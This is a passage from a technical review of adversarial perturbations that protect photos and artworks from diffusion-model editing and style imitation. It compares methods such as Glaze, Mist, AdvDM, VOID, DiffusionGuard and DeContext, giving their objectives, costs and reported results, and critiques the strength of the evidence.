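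Backpropagating through repeated uses of the denoiser takes a lot of memory because the program must keep the intermediate results of each use. The full process did not fit on a 40 GB A100 graphics card, so Salman and colleagues differentiated through only a few denoising steps. Even then, the attack used 33 GB and took 14.4 minutes per image on an A100, according to measurements in *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Salman and colleagues give no memory figure for the encoder attack, but a later encoder-only method, presented in *QRShield* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), needs about 3 GB.

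Salman and colleagues compared the two attacks by making 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measuring how much each set of results differed from the edits of the clean photographs.

| Change to the photograph | FID | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of equal size | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.2 dB |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.9 dB |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.6 dB |

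Both attacks clearly beat random noise, and the diffusion attack beats the encoder attack on every measure. But random noise alone also changes the edits substantially. Salman and colleagues describe the edits after random noise as "almost identical" to the clean ones, yet a PSNR of 19.2 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 28 brightness levels. The FID values come from only 60 images, so the order of the three rows is more reliable than the distances between them. None of the scores measures whether an edit failed.

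Salman and colleagues did not expect a perturbation to work on all future models. They proposed that developers plant the existing perturbations in new models as backdoors, so that photographs people had protected years earlier would still disrupt them. Every important developer would have to cooperate, voluntarily or by law.

### Glaze

A grey target changes more than necessary if a painter only wants to keep a style from being copied. The model can still learn that a picture shows a mountain, as long as it learns the wrong way of painting one. The decoder has to rebuild the picture from the latent, so the latent must hold nearly everything about it, including objects, positions, colours and style, and changing all of that takes a large perturbation. *Glaze* reports that Fawkes and LowKey, two tools designed to defeat face recognition, failed to prevent imitation of paintings even when their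 changes were highly visible.

Nobody has a formula for style, so Glaze makes a copy of the painting in another style and uses the copy as the target. Stable Diffusion repaints the artwork $x$ in a style $T$, keeping the subject and composition, to give $\Omega(x,T)$. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, moving the latent of one towards the latent of the other should change mainly the style. The perturbation minimises

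$$\lVert \mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T)) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

The second term replaces the pixel budget. It is zero while the perceptual distance LPIPS stays below $p$, normally 0.05, and above $p$ it rises at a rate set by $\alpha$. Individual pixels may therefore change a lot if the LPIPS distance for the whole image stays small.

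The target style $T$ should differ noticeably from the artist's own. Glaze computes the average latent of the artist's work and of each of 1,119 candidate styles, keeps the candidates whose distance from the artist's average falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and picks one at random. An artist gets the best protection by using the same target for every picture. The optimisation runs for 500 steps, which took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX GPU and 7.3 minutes on a CPU.

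The Glaze team tested the method on imitations it generated itself. Four living artists supplied 26 to 34 unpublished works each, and the team took 30 works by each of 195 historical painters from WikiArt. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of an artist's works for 3,000 steps and generated new pictures from the captions of the rest. For the four living artists and nine of the historical painters, artists then looked at four imitations beside four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. A rating of "successful" or "very successful" counted as a success.

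| LPIPS limit $p$ | Artists who rated the protection successful | Imitations assigned to another genre by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The success rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the training pictures were perturbed. It was 92% when the team uploaded protected pictures to scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service whose model they did not know. In the main survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% were willing to post a picture perturbed at $p = 0.05$, and about a third would post one at $p = 0.2$, where the change is plainly visible.

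The difference between 4.6% and 93.3% is too large for generous rating alone to explain. However, the participants came from artists' own networks, many were worried about AI imitation, and they counted a poor picture as successful protection even if it kept the style. Januseva and Zarina's later survey found a much weaker effect, especially at Glaze's default setting. That study used one artist's drawings and a different training method, so it does not refute the original result, but it suggests that not every artist should expect 93%.

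The team released Glaze as a free application in March 2023, and the paper *Glaze* reports more than 740,000 downloads by June of that year. An undated award page, Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, gives a total above 1.3 million and reports that thousands of artists use WebGlaze, the online version. In November 2026, the project's website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2 for Windows, which supports newer NVIDIA graphics cards. Version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack.

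The claims on Glaze's website are more cautious than those in the paper. According to the current site, the tool works less well, or not at all, for styles that a base model has already learned, such as Impressionism or Van Gogh's, whereas the ratings in the paper were nearly as high for historical painters as for living ones. The site also lists two known attacks, one of which purifies protected images.

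### Mist and the choice of target

PhotoGuard's encoder attack and AdvDM's attack on the denoising loss were each designed with one use of the image in mind. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, joined them in a single objective:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; w\;\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\lVert n - n_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lVert \mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\rVert_2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noised latent of the perturbed image, $y$ is the target picture and $w$ is the weight of the denoising term, 10,000 by default. The program runs 100 PGD steps of size 1/255 within a budget of 17/255, and computes both terms at each step. Liang and Wu perturbed paintings by Van Gogh, personalised Stable Diffusion on them and generated 50 pictures for each version. High FID and low precision indicate poor imitations.

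| Objective | Textual inversion: FID | Precision | DreamBooth: FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 238 | 0.90 | 274 | 0.88 |
| Encoder term only | 419 | 0.04 | 393 | 0.26 |
| Both, $w = 10^3$ | 454 | 0.02 | 429 | 0.04 |
| Both, $w = 10^4$ | 371 | 0.22 | 445 | 0.10 |
| Both, $w = 10^5$ | 416 | 0.04 | 357 | 0.26 |
| Denoising term only | 466 | 0.02 | 376 | 0.38 |

The denoising term did the most damage to textual inversion, which does not change the denoiser's weights. It did less damage than the encoder term to DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser. Liang and Wu point out that DreamBooth normally leaves the encoder frozen, so an error in the latent persists throughout training. Combining the two terms worked well on both tasks at $w = 10^3$, but the default weight gave the weakest result on textual inversion. The scores vary irregularly as $w$ grows, and Liang and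 Wu suggest that the two terms partly interfere with each other. With one painter and 50 pictures per cell, chance could also explain much of this variation.

Liang and Wu write that PhotoGuard fails against textual inversion, yet their own encoder term nearly wiped out the imitation there. The target may account for the difference, as they used a dense, repeating pattern of the word "MIST" instead of plain grey. They tested four targets with the encoder term and DreamBooth:

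| Target picture | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 326 | 0.28 |
| Art in the Sistine Chapel | 380 | 0.02 |
| A building | 498 | 0.00 |
| Repeated "MIST" pattern | 393 | 0.26 |

The black image was the worst target by both scores. A blank target can remove information from the latent but gives the model no false pattern to learn. If every training picture is pushed towards the same detailed target, the model learns that pattern as part of the style during fine-tuning. Liang and Wu also conclude that high contrast helps, citing the building and the "MIST" pattern. The FID values support this, but the low-contrast Sistine Chapel picture was a far better target than the "MIST" pattern by precision, so four targets are too few to settle the question.

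### A part-by-part comparison from 2023

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) compared attacks on the encoder with attacks on other parts of the model. Most attacks at the time targeted either the encoder or the final output. For each part, the researchers looked for a perturbation that moved that part's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. They used 100 photographs with five editing prompts each, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 15 PGD steps and a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

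| Part attacked | Match with prompt (CLIP) | PSNR against clean edit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | – | 168 |
| None, Gaussian noise added | 34.2 | 15.5 | 179 |
| Encoder | 33.8 | 15.6 | 173 |
| Quantisation layer after the encoder | 34.5 | 16.2 | 168 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.9 | 11.8 | 206 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.4 | 14.9 | 206 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.5 | 16.2 | 171 |
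| Denoiser: feed-forward layers | 31.7 | 13.5 | 190 |
| Quantisation layer before the decoder | 33.2 | 13.4 | 203 |
| Decoder | 34.1 | 15.1 | 184 |

The ResNet blocks, the convolutional layers that perform much of the denoiser's computation, were the weakest part. The encoder attack was barely distinguishable in effect from Gaussian noise. This result may not apply to PhotoGuard and Glaze, because the attack differed from theirs in important ways. It had no target and only pushed the latent away from its starting point, in 15 steps instead of PhotoGuard's 200. In addition, the CLIP score measures how well the image matches the prompt, and an encoder attack leaves that match largely intact.

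The result also depended on the task. For inpainting, attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score from 34.4 to 33.0, a larger drop than from attacking any other part, although the ResNet attack changed the pictures more. The study is still useful as early evidence that a weak version of the encoder attack achieves very little. Later studies used better-matched attacks to determine whether the encoder or the denoiser is the main weakness.

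### QRShield

Like Mist, Mo and colleagues use a repeating target, but they build it directly as a latent instead of starting from a picture, because the attack compares latents. They chose the target's features by testing how the model responds to different patterns.

In one test, they removed bands of spatial frequencies from the latents of artworks, added the same noise to the filtered and unfiltered versions, and compared the denoiser's predictions. Removing fine, high-frequency detail changed the predictions most, even though that detail made up less of the latent's energy. In another test, they pushed only one of the latent's four channels towards a target, and most of the others moved towards it too.

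QRShield therefore uses a target with sharp detail, a repeating pattern and the same content in all four channels. It starts with a small block of numbers that can only be −1 or +1, and tiles it 2 × 2 to fill the latent. It then mixes this target $z_a$ into the latents $z_0$ of the artist's pictures and adjusts the block to maximise

$$\lVert z' - \mathrm{Blur}(z') \rVert_2^2, \qquad z' = (1-\lambda)\,z_0 + \lambda\, z_a$$

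Blurring removes fine detail, so a large difference after blurring means the mixture contains a lot of fine detail. All of an artist's pictures share one target. The perturbation comes from an ordinary encoder attack with two changes to PGD. Each step carries over some of the previous gradient, and the program smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels.

QRShield never runs the denoiser while computing a perturbation, so it needed about 3 GB of memory and 11 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090 graphics card. On the same card, Mist needed about 16 GB and 58 seconds, and Glaze needed 8 GB and 33 seconds.

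Mo and colleagues tested protection on 12 artists with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They measured damage to the output as the FID between pictures from models trained on clean artworks and pictures from models trained on perturbed ones. When the whole denoiser was fine-tuned, QRShield reached 307, Mist 186 and Glaze 149. With LoRA and DreamBooth, QRShield's lead over Mist was smaller, with scores of 383 and 328. The results include no score for how visible each perturbation is, so they do not show whether artists would accept QRShield at the strength that produced these figures.

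The tests of individual features support the earlier finding about blank targets. When Mo and colleagues used an unoptimised target of all zeros, FID was only 153. Fifty optimisation steps raised it to 281. Tiling the target mattered almost as much. FID was 179 without tiling, 307 with 2 × 2 tiling and 189 with 8 × 8 tiling. Giving each channel its own target lowered FID only to 275.

### VOID

All the encoder attacks described so far are designed to move an image's latent somewhere else. Qiu and colleagues found that, in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latents of images protected by earlier methods still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 to the latents of the clean images, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The encoder therefore does not really map a photograph protected by PhotoGuard to a grey card, or a Glazed painting to a Van Gogh.

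VOID exploits a detail of the encoder that the other methods ignore. The encoder gives two numbers for each entry of the latent, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program draws the latent at random from that range:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot n$$

where $n$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Normally $\sigma$ is small and the draw hardly matters. Earlier attacks work on $\mu$, but Qiu and colleagues found that $\sigma$ is far more sensitive to changes in the image. They estimated the Lipschitz constant of each output, a measure of how much it can change for a given change in the input. Averaged over five encoders, it was 0.78 for the mean and 6.46 for the standard deviation, about eight times as high.

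The main part of VOID's objective therefore raises the sum of all the $\sigma$ values, so that the encoder itself obscures the image with noise. A second term acts on the denoiser. Image generators usually run the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. VOID makes the values of that difference as uniform as possible to weaken the prompt's influence. Since the image's owner doesn't know the model user's prompt, VOID uses a caption generated by a captioning model instead. A mask confines the perturbation to the half of the picture where people are least likely to notice changes.

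Qiu and colleagues tested VOID and 24 earlier methods at 8/255 on five image datasets and six editing or personalisation methods. VOID's average FID was 365, compared with 113 for the next best method, 96 for Mist, 94 for Glaze, 28 for PhotoGuard and 14 for random noise. Images generated from VOID-protected inputs were mostly plain noise. VOID's perturbations were less visible than the other methods' by all ten measures in the paper, with a PSNR of 34.4 dB. They took 3.8 minutes to compute and needed 10 GB of memory.

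The test settings put the older methods at a disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues added noise up to step 700 before editing, which shrinks the perturbation's contribution to the latent to about a fifth. The FID for Smooth, the next best method, fell from 158 at step 500 to 7 at step 900, while VOID's rose slightly, from 296 to 306. For any effect to survive at step 900, the corrupted latent must presumably contain very large values.

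The guidance term adds less than the design suggests. In a separate test of the components, the encoder term alone scored 366, and adding the guidance term lowered the score to 350, though it helped on other models and after purification. Most of VOID's effect thus comes from $\sigma$, which may also be a weakness, because a model user could skip the random draw and give the denoiser $\mu$ alone. That would remove the added noise, although the perturbation may distort $\mu$ as well. The paper's table of countermeasures does not include this one. VOID was also weaker on two newer models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, with FIDs of 105 and 87. On these models it distorted shapes and colours instead of producing noise.

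### The structure of Glaze and Nightshade perturbations

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined the perturbations themselves. They processed nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade and with both, then ran all the versions through LightShed, a network trained to find and remove such perturbations.

In a plot of LightShed's internal features, each protected picture stayed close to its original, and within each of these groups the Nightshade versions separated from the Glazed ones. So the perturbations leave a recognisable trace, but the network still represents each picture much like its original. LightShed's features are not the latents of a diffusion model, so this result alone is weak evidence about imitation, but it is consistent with the similarity of 0.65 that Qiu and colleagues measured in a diffusion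 encoder.

The perturbations also follow the structure of the image they protect. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, showed that Glaze and Nightshade add energy mainly along the directions already strong in the artwork. On a drawing of a shaded cube, the added energy followed the cube's edges and shading, whereas random noise would spread evenly in all directions. This alignment may help hide the changes from people, but it also makes them regular enough for a network to learn.

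Another experiment blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and compared the result with the protected version. It is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because the score depends heavily on the patch's original brightness. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lighting dominates the maps on smooth objects.

They report that LightShed detected Glaze in 50% of cases, Nightshade in 93.8% and the two together in 100%. These rates fit 24, 45 and 48 detections out of 48, the number of trials per noise type in the paper's synthetic experiment. They cannot be rates for the nine pictures, since no whole number out of nine gives 50% or 93.8%. In the synthetic experiment, the researchers laid perturbations over a single clean image through six masks at eight strengths, some of them very faint. The results suggest that LightShed finds Nightshade's pattern more easily than Glaze's, and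 the two combined more easily still, but they are not estimates of how often it would detect a Glazed picture on the web.

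## Perturbations aimed at the denoiser

In AdvDM, Liang and colleagues choose a perturbation to make the denoiser's prediction errors as large as possible. The perturbed image still passes through the encoder first, and the gradient runs through both components, so an attack on the denoiser's loss may do some of its damage in the encoder.

### From an improbable image to a high denoising loss

AdvDM starts from the definition of an adversarial example as an image $x' = x+\delta$ that is as improbable as possible under the model. A diffusion model reaches an image through a chain of ever cleaner versions $x'_T, \dots, x'_1$, so the image's probability is a sum over all the chains that could end in it:

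$$p_\theta(x') = \int p_\theta(x'_{0:T})\; dx'_{1:T}$$

Nobody can compute this integral, which runs over millions of values. Liang and colleagues replace it in three moves. They sample chains by adding noise to $x'$ itself and minimise the average probability of those chains. They then switch to maximising the average of $-\log p_\theta$. Finally, they divide by $q(x'_{1:T}\mid x'_0)$, the probability that the noising process produces a given chain, which turns the objective into the bound used in training:

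$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log \frac{p_\theta(x'_{0:T})}{q(x'_{1:T}\mid x'_0)}\right]$$

The division is harmless because the noising process adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to every image, so the average of $\log q$ is the same for every $\delta$. The switch to logarithms is harder to justify. A few extremely improbable chains can raise the average of $-\log p_\theta$ while barely changing the average probability, which depends mostly on the most likely chains. Liang and colleagues write these steps as equalities, but the steps are heuristic.

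The bound has one term per noising step, and each term comes down to the squared error of a noise prediction. For a latent diffusion model, the objective becomes

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\lVert n - n_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

Training lowers this loss by changing the weights, and AdvDM raises it by changing the pixels. The algorithm is short:

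1. Start from the clean image, with $\delta = 0$.
2. Encode the current image.
3. Draw a random timestep $t$ and fresh noise $n$.
4. Mix the latent with the noise to get $z_t$, and run the denoiser once.
5. Compute the error of the prediction and backpropagate it through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels.
6. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
7. Clip the result back into the budget.
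8. Return to line 2 until $N$ steps are complete.

Line 3 draws a new timestep and new noise at each step, so the attack approximates the average over them only across the whole run. When Liang and colleagues applied PGD to the loss without this resampling, the FID of the imitations was 164, compared with 186 with resampling.

They measured the effect of the budget on 100 photographs of aeroplanes from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. They used textual inversion to learn one word from each group of five photographs, then had the model generate 50 pictures per word. Recall, in the last column, is the share of real pictures that fall close to a generated one.

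| Budget | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.0 | 0.659 | 0.242 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 | 0.276 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 | 0.342 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 | 0.464 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 | 0.569 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 | 0.801 |

At 2/255, precision fell by more than half while FID barely changed. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can stay nearly the same while many individual pictures become less like the real ones. But the drop in precision is not enough to conclude that 2/255 protects an image. In another test, Liang and colleagues used a perturbation computed to fool an image classifier, without reference to the diffusion model. It left FID almost unchanged (57 against 55) but lowered precision from 0.55 to 0.31, so precision seems to fall even when a perturbation does little to the imitation as a whole. Precision is also noisy with this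 few pictures, since the clean photographs scored 0.66 in one test and 0.55 in the other.

Larger budgets brought diminishing returns. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised FID by 69 points, while doubling it from 16/255 to 32/255 raised it by 23. Recall rose as the pictures got worse, presumably because the outputs scattered so widely that many real pictures ended up near one of them.

Adding PGD steps also has diminishing returns. On an RTX A4000 graphics card, 10 steps took 1.8 seconds per image and gave an FID of 123, 40 steps took 6.3 seconds and gave 186, and 1,000 steps took 167 seconds and gave 212. Going from 40 to 1,000 steps raised FID by 14% but took about 26 times as long. The 10-step attack may be weaker partly because it leaves some of the perturbation budget unused, since with steps of 1/255, a pixel value ends up at the 8/255 limit only if at least nine of the ten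 signs agree.

An encoder attack with the same settings did nearly as well as AdvDM by FID (175 against 186) and slightly better by precision. The encoder attack put noise in the background of the pictures and left the aeroplanes mostly recognisable, whereas AdvDM changed their shapes and colours.

### Leaving out the denoiser's derivative

Most of AdvDM's cost lies in line 5. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a product:

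$$\nabla_x L = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[\lambda(t)\,\big(n_\theta(z_t,t)-n\big)\;\frac{\partial n_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right]$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is a weight, and the bracket after it is the prediction error. The next factor is the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input, which requires a backward pass through the largest network in the model. The last factor is the derivative of the noised latent, which is computed through the encoder. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) omits the denoiser's derivative, which amounts to replacing it with an identity matrix. The denoiser then only has to run forwards. The program treats the prediction error as the gradient at the latent and backpropagates from there through the encoder alone.

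The shortcut, borrowed from text-to-3D generation, cut memory from about 16 GB to 8 GB and time from 65 to 30 seconds per image, for 100 steps at a budget of 16/255. It did about as much damage as AdvDM. At three editing strengths, the FID of the edits ranged from 243 to 299 with the shortcut and from 252 to 297 with AdvDM, compared with 62 to 84 for edits of clean images.

Even with a factor dropped, the shortened gradient corresponds to a sensible objective. Moving a noisy latent along the noise predicted by a trained denoiser makes the latent less probable under the model. Xue and colleagues show that the shortened gradient is, up to weighting, the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noised versions of the image and the model's distribution at the same noise level. Since the spread of the added noise is fixed, raising this divergence means lowering the average log-probability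 of the noised image. The shortcut is thus arguably closer to AdvDM's original definition than the full gradient is.

Xue and colleagues then reversed the sign and lowered the loss. The edits came out blurred, even though lowering the loss should make an image easier for the model. In a survey, 53 people ranked the methods by how well they protected images. Lowering the loss scored 4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.23 for PhotoGuard, 3.19 for Mist, 2.03 for AdvDM and 1.16 for unprotected images. Respondents also found its perturbations the most natural-looking, perhaps because the pattern follows the edges in the picture. By FID, however, lowering the loss did less damage than raising it (206 to 232, against 243 to 299).

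Xue and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the probability the model assigns to images. They assume, unrealistically, that the model has learned exactly its training pictures and nothing else. At any given noise level, its distribution would then be a cloud of Gaussian noise around each picture. Moving an image towards higher probability would pull it towards an average of the training pictures, which would be blurry.

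How well lowering the loss works also seems to depend on the task. The edits shown in the paper add noise only 20% or 30% of the way, so most of a blurred latent survives into the result. For textual inversion, Xue and colleagues give the version that lowers the loss one star out of three and the version that raises it three stars. This makes sense, because textual inversion works by lowering the denoising loss, and a picture that already has a low loss does little to disrupt that process.

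### Why some timesteps are worth more than others

AdvDM samples all timesteps with equal probability, although some are more informative than others. A change in the latent is scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in $z_t$, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor, almost to zero by the last noising steps. PGD worsens the problem because it discards the size of the gradient, so a sample from the noisy end of the schedule moves every pixel value as far as an informative one, but in a much more random direction.

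*SimAC* (2023) deals with this by measuring the gradient at different timesteps for each image and gradually narrowing the range to intervals of at most 100 timesteps where the gradient is large. The paper also points out that late noising steps destroy fine detail, which is where most of a perturbation lies.

*Disrupting Diffusion* (2024) varies the size of the PGD step instead. If $N_t$ is the total size of the gradient at timestep $t$ and $H_t$ is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the image, the score for a timestep is

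$$\mathrm{HQS}(t) = \mathrm{norm}(N_t) - \mathrm{norm}(H_t)$$

with both terms rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high when the gradient is strong and concentrated in one area, such as a face, and the method then takes larger steps.

A third option is to average gradients from several timesteps before taking the sign, as in *Make the Most of Everything* (2025). In that paper's tests, the loss fluctuated when each PGD step used a single random timestep but rose steadily when it used an average. Averaging first also keeps some of the information that the sign discards, because timesteps with large gradients count for more. However, each PGD step requires several runs of the denoiser. Dong and colleagues similarly average over a chosen set of timesteps in their method, SIFM. Its loss pushes the denoiser's intermediate features away from their values for the clean image and shrinks their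 overall size.

The case for avoiding noisy timesteps depends on the perturbed image reaching the denoiser only inside the noised latent, as it does in textual inversion, DreamBooth and partial-noise editing. Inpainting models and many newer editors also give the denoiser a separate, noise-free copy of the image at every step. For these models the noisiest timesteps matter most, because the latent then contains almost nothing of the image and the model has to get its content from the copy.

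### DiffusionGuard and the first denoising step

Stable Diffusion Inpainting receives the noisy latent, a mask, and the source picture with the region to be replaced blanked out. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's predictions at each step and found that it produced fine details of the kept region, such as a face, in the first step. Ordinary diffusion models begin with coarse outlines and add detail later. Fine-tuning trained the inpainting model to copy the kept region from the source picture, which it can do immediately.

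DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only this step:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert n_\theta(x_T;\, c,\, T,\, M,\, x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_T$ is random noise, $c$ a prompt and $M$ the mask of the region to keep. The objective does not compare the prediction with the true noise. It just makes the prediction as large as possible. Each PGD step needs one run of the denoiser, whereas PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process needs several.

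Editing with a mask poses an extra difficulty because only the part of the perturbation inside the kept region reaches the model, and the model user draws the mask. Someone who wants to put a face into a new scene can draw the mask tightly around the face and discard the rest of the perturbation. DiffusionGuard therefore changes the mask at every PGD step. It moves the points on the outline of the owner's mask inwards by random, smoothed distances and fills in the new shape.

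Choi and colleagues tested the method on 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, using five masks and ten prompts per picture, for a total of 2,100 edits. The image owner's program was given one of the five masks. All methods had a budget of 16/255 and the same computing time. CLIP similarity in the table measures how well the edit matched the prompt, so a lower score means better protection.

| Protection | PSNR against clean edit, new masks | CLIP similarity, known mask | CLIP similarity, new masks |
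|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.15 | 30.72 |
| DiffusionGuard | 13.19 dB | 26.55 | 29.05 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.53 dB | 27.89 | 30.30 |
| AdvDM | 13.37 dB | – | 30.97 |
| Mist | 14.51 dB | – | 30.79 |
| Score distillation, loss lowered | 14.32 dB | – | 30.78 |

Judging by PSNR, AdvDM changed the edits almost as much as DiffusionGuard did, but edits of AdvDM-protected pictures matched the prompt as well as edits of unprotected ones. Mist and the score-distillation method did not lower the match either. DiffusionGuard lowered the similarity to the prompt by 3.6 points with the known mask and by 1.7 points with new masks. PhotoGuard kept less than a fifth of its effect with new masks. Human raters compared the edits in pairs for quality and match with the prompt, and their choices also favoured DiffusionGuard over PhotoGuard as protection, by about 17 percentage points.

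DiffusionGuard took 11 seconds to match the result PhotoGuard reached in 90, and at a budget of 6/255 it matched PhotoGuard at 16/255. Both comparisons use PSNR against the clean edit, and AdvDM's row in the table shows that this metric can be misleading.

### Attacks through cross-attention

The cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the picture. Each one computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q f,\quad K = W_K c,\quad V = W_V c$$

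where $f$ holds the features of the picture, $c$ those of the prompt and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the match between each position in the picture and each word into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses those weights to mix information from the words into the picture. Custom Diffusion, a personalisation method, trains only $W_K$ and $W_V$, because these matrices hold few of the model's parameters but change a great deal in fine-tuning.

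*Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAAT, which is based on the same observation. At each of 250 steps, CAAT computes the denoising loss on the perturbed photographs and backpropagates once. It then uses the gradients to adjust $W_K$ and $W_V$ to lower the loss, and the pixels to raise it. The perturbation is therefore computed against a model that keeps adapting to it, much as a model user's own copy will. On an RTX 3090 card, CAAT took about two and a half minutes, compared with five and a half for Anti-DreamBooth and five for Mist.

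Xu and colleagues perturbed photographs of ten celebrities and tried four ways of personalising Stable Diffusion 2.1, including SVDiff, a lighter form of fine-tuning. The table gives the FID of the resulting pictures. It includes CAAT at two budgets because the paper's main comparison gives CAAT twice the budget of Anti-DreamBooth.

| Perturbation | Custom Diffusion | DreamBooth | SVDiff | Textual inversion |
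|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 179 | 218 | 242 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, 0.05 | 207 | 307 | 308 | 378 |
| Mist, 32/255 | 233 | 275 | 317 | 348 |
| CAAT, 0.05 | 225 | 251 | 307 | 302 |
| CAAT, 0.10 | 250 | 371 | 355 | 396 |

At its default budget, CAAT has the highest FID in every column. At Anti-DreamBooth's budget, it leads only on Custom Diffusion, which trains the same matrices that CAAT adapts to. It ties on SVDiff and falls well behind on DreamBooth and textual inversion, so its clearest advantage is speed.

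These results also do not show that cross-attention is a weak point. CAAT updates the cross-attention weights, but the gradient that shapes its perturbation comes from the whole model. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, a short, untargeted attack on the output of the cross-attention layers hardly changed the edits.

Other methods target the attention weights themselves. *Disrupting Diffusion* adds a term that erases attention to individual words of the prompt. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) redirects attention towards a concept chosen in advance. In one example, the model's attention maps for two pictures picked out a cow and some people before the perturbation. Afterwards, the maps no longer responded to these and focused sharply on the word "Ronaldo", as if the footballer were in the pictures.

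The most unusual feature of this method is that it uses the same perturbation for every image. An owner can add it without optimising it for each picture, and the paper reports that it works about as well as perturbations made for single images. But anyone who obtains the perturbation, for instance by comparing a protected picture with its original, could subtract it from every other protected picture.

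### DeContext and editors built on transformers

Many current editors use a transformer as the denoiser instead of the older convolutional network. A transformer represents its inputs as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and uses attention to exchange information between them. FLUX.1 Kontext combines tokens from the prompt, the picture it is generating, and the source picture (the context) in one sequence. It is trained with flow matching, a variant of diffusion. The noised latent is a linear mixture, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,n$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts $n - z_0$, and the loss is again a squared error.

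Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the obvious adaptation of AdvDM, which was to raise this loss. The edits became slightly blurred and the lighting changed, but the person stayed recognisable. On photographs from VGGFace2, the identity score fell only from 0.78 to 0.60.

They then tried an intervention inside the model. While it generated a picture, they deleted the attention from the tokens of the new picture to those of the source. The result depended on the prompt alone, with no trace of the person in the photograph. Attention is thus the route by which the source picture influences the output, and DeContext looks for a perturbation that closes this route without touching the model. It minimises the share of attention that goes to the source:

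$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{q}\Big(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{source}} A_{qk}\Big)$$

$A_{qk}$ is the weight that token $q$ of the new picture gives to token $k$ of the source. The mean covers all tokens of the new picture, in every attention head of every transformer block under attack.

Shen and colleagues attack only timesteps 980 to 1000 out of 1,000, because the gradient with respect to the source picture was largest at the start of denoising. The picture being generated is almost pure noise at these steps, so random noise can stand in for it and the image owner does not need an example of the finished edit. Within the network, the attack covers roughly the first 26 of the 38 "single" blocks, which come after 19 "double" blocks that handle text and images in separate streams. Attacking all the double blocks instead left an identity score of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for the early single blocks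 and 0.20 for the later ones. Each of the 800 PGD steps also draws one of 60 editing instructions, such as adding glasses or moving the person to a beach, to keep the perturbation from depending on any single prompt.

With the prompt "a photo of this person", which was not among the 60, DeContext lowered the identity score from 0.78 to 0.16 on VGGFace2 and from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ. A face detector still found a face in every output. The model produced a plausible portrait of someone else, whereas AdvDM and similar attacks usually result in a visibly damaged picture. On Step1X-Edit, a second transformer-based editor, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.13.

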